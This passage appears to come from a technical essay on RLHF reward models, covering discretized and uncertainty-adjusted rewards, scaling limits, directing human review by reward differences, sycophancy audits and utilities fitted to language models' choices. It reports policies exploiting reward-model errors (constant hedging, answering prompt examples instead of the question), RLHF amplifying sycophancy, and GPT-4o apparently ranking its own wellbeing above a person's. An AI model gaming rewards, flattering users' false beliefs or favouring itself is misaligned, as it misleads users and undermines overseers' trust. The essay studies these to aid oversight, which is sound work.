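Even the order of the scores can contain too much detail, because a reward model may rank one correct answer above another. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Barbora Strýcová and Hsieh Su-wei won the women's doubles together, so both are correct, but the Skywork reward model scored Strýcová −1.7 and Hsieh −8.2. Read as log-odds, the difference of 6.5 means that 99.8% of judges would prefer "Strýcová". The model scored Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, slightly below Jack Sock, who won nothing that year.

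Raw scores, normalized scores and ranks all encourage a policy to learn such preferences. Viswanathan and colleagues instead group answers that the reward model can't clearly tell apart:

1. Score each answer four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the reward model's connections. The variation between runs gives a rough measure of uncertainty.
2. For each pair of answers, estimate the probability that their scores differ by less than a cutoff.
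3. Put answers in the same group if this probability is high enough for every pair in the group.
4. Give each group a whole number according to its rank.

For Skywork, the cutoff is 10 and the required probability is 80%. If the scores of Strýcová and Hsieh each had a standard deviation of 1, they would have a 99% chance of differing by less than 10, so the two could share a group. Farah and Sock would also be grouped together, so a correct answer and a wrong one would earn the same reward.

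On a benchmark with several correct answers per question, the method treated equally good answers as ties more often but sometimes missed real differences. For a reward model called GRM, the share of pairs of equally good answers that it treated as ties rose from 41% to 79%, while the share of unequal pairs that it ranked correctly fell from 97% to 83%. For Skywork, the first figure rose from 42% to 53% and the second fell only from 99% to 97%.

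In one experiment, the researchers knew which preference was unwanted. They trained a reward model on comparisons, 80% of which favored following instructions and 20% of which favored hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores learned to hedge constantly and got worse at following instructions. Training on grouped scores reduced the hedging and preserved the policy's ability. This is good evidence that training on small reward differences can produce unwanted behavior in a policy.

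They then trained a Llama model with four existing reward models, two KL weights and three tests. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they report no significant losses in the others. On the MATH test, the untrained model scored 47.2%. These are the results with GRM:

| KL weight | Raw scores | Grouped scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39.5% | 45.9% |
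| 0.05 | 48.5% | 49.0% |

With the weak penalty, grouping helped considerably, but both policies were worse than the untrained model. Raising the penalty helped the raw scores more than grouping did, and grouping made little difference once the penalty was raised. With the second version of Skywork and the stronger penalty, the average fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of the three runs learned to answer the examples in the prompt instead of the question. The three runs varied so much that this drop does not count as significant.

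Grouping also depends on the size of reward differences, not just their order, because it ignores differences below a cutoff in reward units. The researchers used cutoffs of 10 for Skywork and 0.08 for another reward model, after testing on 13 handwritten prompts. If some differences below the cutoff reflect real improvements, the policy can't learn from them.

### Adjusting rewards for uncertainty

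Some of the reward models described earlier give each output a distribution of scores, and several ordinary reward models together can do the same. KL-penalized training needs a single number per output. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives two candidates for that number.

The first starts from the best policy, which multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β). If r is uncertain, we can average this factor over its possible values. The single reward that produces the same factor is

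β ln E[exp(r/β)]

where E stands for the average. Because the exponential grows so fast, a small chance of a very high score counts for a lot, and the adjusted reward is never below the mean.

For a cautious version, imagine an opponent who may replace the reward model's distribution with a worse one but pays a cost, weighted by β, for changing it. The output's reward is its average under the opponent's best choice plus that cost, which comes to

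−β ln E[exp(−r/β)]

This is never above the mean. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the two formulas simplify to μ + s²/(2β) and μ − s²/(2β).

Suppose A scores 0.85 higher than B on average, A's score has a standard deviation of 0.5, and B's score is certain.

| β | Mean difference | First formula | Cautious formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
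| 0.1 | 0.85 | 2.10 | −0.40 |

Uncertainty barely matters at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the cautious formula reverses the order and favours B. A small β lets the policy move far towards high scores, so an overrated output can do more damage.

The cautious version makes sense whenever training is likely to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Outputs unlike the training data have uncertain scores, and the first formula would reward the policy for producing them. If the uncertainty comes from disagreement between people instead, caution means avoiding outputs that some people would hate. That may be reasonable, but it is a choice about whose preferences matter and doesn't correct any error in the reward model.

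Hahami and colleagues show that several existing methods are special cases of the cautious formula. A very large β gives the mean of the reward models' scores, and a very small β gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula matches a common rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

The normal formula can be badly wrong when the reward models' scores fall into two separate groups. Suppose eight of ten models score an output 2 and the other two score it −2. At β = 0.1, the exact cautious reward is −1.8, close to the lowest score, but the normal formula gives about −12, far below any model's score.

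The paper is purely theoretical and includes no training runs. Its formulas show how to use the spread of scores, s, as a measure of uncertainty, but they assume that s is accurate and don't provide a way to estimate it. Because the penalty is proportional to s², overestimating s by a factor of two makes the penalty four times too large. If s comes from several reward models, their free constants can inflate it, as the previous section explained.

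### How far the data can support training

All these methods limit how hard a policy chases high scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far it is worth going with a given number of comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a policy at a KL distance of at most K from the reference model, they prove that the gain in true reward, in standard deviations, can't exceed

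√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

For example, 100,000 comparisons with p = 1% give ln(2,001) = 7.6, which puts the ceiling at 3.9 standard deviations. Moving further than K = 7.6 cannot raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Ten times as much data raises the ceiling only to 4.5 standard deviations.

The same ceiling applies to noise-free choices, which reveal only order, and to Bradley-Terry choices, which also contain information about the size of reward differences. Aouad and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a policy can get within a constant factor of the ceiling with either kind of choice. Their proof for Bradley-Terry choices scores each answer by its share of wins, so knowing the size of the differences is not essential for finding good answers in this model. But the task is to pick a good answer for each prompt separately, and improving the answer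 to one prompt never makes the answer to another worse. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem concerns trade-offs between prompts, for which the sizes are essential.

The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 of its choices. The square-root formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the true gains, both for best-of-n selection and for KL-penalized policies. A developer can use the formula to decide when to stop lowering β. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the relevant data, collecting more comparisons helps more than lowering β further.

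## Using differences to direct human oversight

People can't check every judgment a reward model makes, so developers need a rule for which to accept and which to send to a reviewer. Reward differences are a convenient basis for this rule because the reward model has already computed them.

### Accepting judgments above a threshold

On the probability reading, a judge agrees with the reward model 95.3% of the time at Δ = 3, and more often at larger differences. A developer who accepts the model's verdicts only for pairs with Δ above 3 can therefore expect judges from the same pool to disagree with at most 4.7% of those verdicts. To limit disagreement to 1%, the developer would raise the threshold to ln 99 ≈ 4.6.

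This limit holds only if the reward model is calibrated on the pairs that the developer accepts. If its differences are twice as large as they should be, a difference of 3 should be 1.5, and the disagreement can reach 18%.

Annotators can also disagree without any of them being wrong. If 70% of people prefer A to B as a matter of taste, there is a 30% chance that one more person will prefer B. Sending a pair to a reviewer helps most when the reviewer can find out something the annotators didn't know, for example by looking up a fact or running code.

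The strength reading supports a different use. If Δ measures value, choosing the wrong answer at Δ = 4 loses twice as much value as at Δ = 2, so a developer can rank possible errors by the harm they would do, but not by how often they happen. The order reading supports neither use, because under that reading the size of a difference has no meaning.

### Choosing what to review first

Suppose a reviewer has time to check only one of four pairs. The reward differences below are calibrated forecasts of the reviewer's verdict. The losses are invented, and a loss of 1 is the harm done by a spelling mistake.

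| Pair | Δ | Chance that the reviewer disagrees | Loss if the wrong answer goes out | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good answer or the same one misspelled | 4.6 | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Two similar greetings | 0.1 | 47.5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two different doses of a medicine | 0.4 | 40% | 500 | 200 |
| Sound or plainly dangerous medical advice | 4.6 | 1% | 500 | 5 |

The reviewer should start with the doses. Someone who interpreted Δ as strength would start with the misspelled answer or the dangerous advice, which have the same Δ, and leave the doses until later. Someone who looked only for uncertainty would start with the greetings, where a mistake hardly matters.

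Sorting by Δ in either direction fails because expected loss is the product of two numbers, and Δ provides only one. The other must come from a measure of preference strength, such as stated payments or comparisons between preferences.

A rough idea of the harm is sometimes enough to decide what to review first. The doses are more uncertain and more serious than the spelling, so they come first whatever the exact losses are. Choosing between the greetings and the dangerous advice requires a closer comparison of harms, because the reviewer is about 48 times as likely to disagree about the greetings. The advice should come first only if a mistake there is more than 48 times as bad.

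### A threshold in practice

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, tested a threshold on reward models they had trained without comparisons, using the next message that chatbot users wrote after receiving an answer. A language model graded each message from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction), and the researchers dropped the unclear ones, which left about 186,000 answers. The reward model estimates the probabilities that an answer's grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is 1 plus their sum.

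The score is therefore an expected grade, and differences are measured in grades instead of log-odds. A difference cannot exceed 3, so the threshold from the example above would accept nothing.

On the normal-difficulty pairs of RM-Bench, a reward-difference threshold of 0.2 kept about half of the pairs, and the reward model ranked 87% of those correctly. Its accuracy on all pairs was 77% or 78%, depending on model size, so it must have ranked roughly 67% to 70% of the other half correctly. Out of 1,000 pairs, perfect reviewers who checked the 500 with small differences would correct between 150 and 165 mistakes and leave 65 in the unchecked pairs. Checking a random 500 would correct only about 110.

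That is a useful gain, but a 13% error rate among the accepted pairs is too high for many purposes. Raising the threshold would lower the error rate but leave more pairs for people to judge. Peng and colleagues fitted the conversion to probabilities on half of the benchmark and measured an expected calibration error of 2.8% on the other half, compared with 8.8% for an older reward model. A developer would need to repeat the fit on their own data. The researchers suggest referring uncertain pairs to stronger models or human experts, but left this for future work.

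### When people agree on the wrong answer

Low uncertainty about what people choose doesn't mean they choose well. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer a plausible wrong answer to the correct one. A perfectly calibrated reward model scores the wrong answer 2.2 higher, and more annotations only make that estimate more precise. Other reward models trained on the same labels would probably agree. If a developer accepts any difference above 2 without human review, no reviewer would see this comparison.

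In the user feedback in *WILDREWARD*, for example, users often complained when the chatbot rightly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such complaints and corrected 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. With the correction, the smaller reward model preferred the refusal in 90.4% of the test pairs where refusing was right, up from 28.5%. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer is the right one, fell from 97% to 72%.

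Developers can look for shared mistakes by having experts check a random sample of the accepted pairs. If the experts find no errors in 300 pairs, the error rate is probably below 1%, because a sample that size would be error-free only about 5% of the time if the rate were 1%.

Another approach is to predict correctness instead of preference. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built a judge from a language model with a trained output layer that gives probabilities for a set of options. They give the judge a maths problem and an answer, and ask whether the final answer is correct. They ask with the options in both orders, average the results and rescale the probability using 1,024 answers known to be right or wrong. A 95% threshold on this probability limits errors directly, and the scores have no free constant for each prompt.

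The difference between two such scores also has a clear meaning. If A has a 90% chance of being correct and B has a 60% chance, their log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, so Δ = 1.79 and σ(Δ) = 86%. If the two answers are right or wrong independently of each other, this is the chance that A is the correct one, given that exactly one of them is:

0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 86%

It says nothing about how many people would prefer A.

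Agnihotri and Kapoor used the judge's probability as the reward for training a small Qwen model. The model's accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as when the answer key provided the reward (76.9%). Random rewards added only 0.65 points. On 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same language model's ordinary next-word probabilities. This is encouraging because training a policy can spoil a reward model's calibration.

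The judge did worse on hard problems. In a run on 1,758 problems that the policy had mostly failed before training, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. An overseer most needs a reliable warning on these problems, so it makes sense to check the calibration on them separately. The rescaling also needs some questions with known answers, which are hard to find for matters of taste or judgment.

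### Auditing a reward model for sycophancy

Before training a policy, an overseer may want to know whether the reward model will give it a bad habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies one such habit, agreeing with a user's false belief. In one of the paper's prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can.

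An audit could show people pairs of answers, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, but counting how often they choose agreement doesn't establish which kind has the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers can win almost every comparison and still have a lower average reward, because a few agreeing answers with extremely low scores are enough to pull the average down.

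As a small example with invented numbers, suppose all correcting answers score 0. Of the agreeing answers, 90% are warm and fluent and score 1.39, so judges prefer each of them to a correction 80% of the time. The other 10% are garbled and score −14, so judges almost never choose them.

- Agreeing answers win 0.9 × 80% = 72% of comparisons.
- Their average reward, compared with a correction, is 0.9 × 1.39 − 0.1 × 14 = −0.15.

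The win rate suggests that training will increase sycophancy, and the average reward gap suggests the opposite. To find out which is right, recall that the best policy weights each output by exp(r/β). Adding up the outputs in each group shows that training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by

(average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers)

where the averages are over the reference model's own answers. If that model agrees with the user half the time, the results are:

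| KL weight β | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9995 | 49.99% |
| 10 | 1.06 | 51% |
| 1 | 3.6 | 78% |

The average reward gap gives the right direction only when the penalty is so strong that the policy barely changes. With a weaker penalty, the policy stops writing garbled answers and writes more of the warm, agreeing ones. Best-of-n selection has a similar effect. With n = 4, about 91% of the selected answers agree with the user.

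The win rate can also fail to show which behavior training will favor. Suppose corrections score 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 10% score 5. The agreeing answers win only 34% of comparisons with a correction, but training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 15.

An auditor should therefore compute the ratio of exponential averages, using the β that the developer plans to train with. The auditor needs the reward model's own scores for a large sample of answers, because a few very high scores can dominate the average. Shapira and colleagues show that the average log-odds of people's choices equals the average reward gap when the choices fit the reward model's formula, but that the two can have opposite signs when they don't. In one example with four answers, the average log-odds are 0.32 in favour of agreement, while the average gap in fitted rewards is 0.07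 in favour of correction.

The researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward for 30% to 40% of the prompts. As a separate policy selected the best answer from larger and larger sets, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. So the average gap was a reasonable guide in practice, perhaps because real scores rarely have tails as extreme as those in the example. Some of the gap may come from style, since the two kinds of answer were written under different instructions.

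A developer who finds the bias can subtract β times the logarithm of the ratio from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the example with β = 1, subtracting ln 3.6 = 1.28 brings the share of agreeing answers back to 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible while preventing an increase in sycophancy. They haven't tested it in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with a false belief.

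### When the preferences are the model's own

Researchers also fit scores to the choices of AI systems to learn what those systems favour. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and required the answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, then fitted a Thurstone model, which gives each of the 500 outcomes a mean score and a spread.

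The fitted scores matched larger models' choices well. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's scores predicted 92.0% of its choices on pairs left out of the fit, while the same procedure applied to random choices predicted 50.3%. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. These results are strong evidence that the scores capture an order.

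The most striking results are exchange rates. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

They then looked for the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give the same utility. They report that, for GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The model also appeared to rank its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's.

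An exchange rate needs less than the strength reading. It marks the point where the model is indifferent, and any change to the utilities that preserves their order leaves this point where it is. But it does require choices that respond to the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp(gap in b / a), so a small a turns a slight preference into a large ratio. With a spread of 1 for each outcome, a rate of ten to one can come from either of these:

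- With a = 1, the model picks the favoured country 95% of the time when the numbers are equal.
- With a = 0.1, it does so only 56% of the time.

Auditors should therefore report the choice rates next to the exchange rate. They should also ask the model directly to choose between ten American lives and one Japanese life, and check whether its choices split evenly.

Claims about the size of a difference need an interval scale. Mazeika and colleagues describe utilities as unique only up to monotonic transformations, which means that only their order is meaningful. Preferences over lotteries could justify an interval scale. If a model is indifferent between one outcome and a coin toss between two others, the first lies halfway between them in utility. The researchers compared the fitted utility of such lotteries with the average utility of their outcomes and found that the two were closer in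 more capable models. This approximate match is the paper's best evidence for treating the differences as amounts.

Critics doubt that the choices reflect stable preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) used rating scales to repeat the comparison of countries. GPT-4o rated lives in some countries above lives in others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but consistently rated them as equal on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models give answers such as "equal preference" and "depends", and found that they gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of questions about their stated preferences.

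In partial reply, Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model forced to choose between equally good options often expresses indifference by always picking the same letter. GPT-4o, for instance, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently took the money when the offer was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, so such indifference can't create a ranking of countries. They also expect a model to deny such rankings when asked outright.

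The reply explains the position effects well, but not what a small, consistent preference means when the model would have chosen "equal" if that were an option. The neutral answer could be a trained response that hides a preference, or the preference could exist only because the model had to choose.

The robustness checks don't settle this either. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities remained highly correlated when they changed the language, wording or option labels, or put the question after long software logs. But a correlation across outcomes as different as a coffee mug and an asteroid impact can stay high even if the small gaps between countries change.

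Money may not offer a firmer unit. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single stable utility in dollars can reproduce language models' numerical judgments, and concludes that those judgments are not self-consistent. The models in the test judge on behalf of a person who has described their preferences, so the result bears only indirectly on a model's own preferences. The paper also notes that even a successful fit would cover only the items and prompts tested.

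In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether fitted preferences affect what a model does. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven language models and predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges who didn't know the outcomes compared texts written for outcomes the model had ranked high with texts written for outcomes it had ranked low.

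The judges preferred the texts written for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since they produced the preferred text 76.8% of the time when told how important it was to do well. They also responded to the sponsor, since texts written to fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written without a sponsor.

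These results count against treating a fitted difference as a measure of how hard a model will work for an outcome, but they don't show whether it predicts decisions. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. A model that makes the same effort for either outcome could still favour one of them when allocating money or medical care, so an overseer should test the fitted preferences on such decisions.
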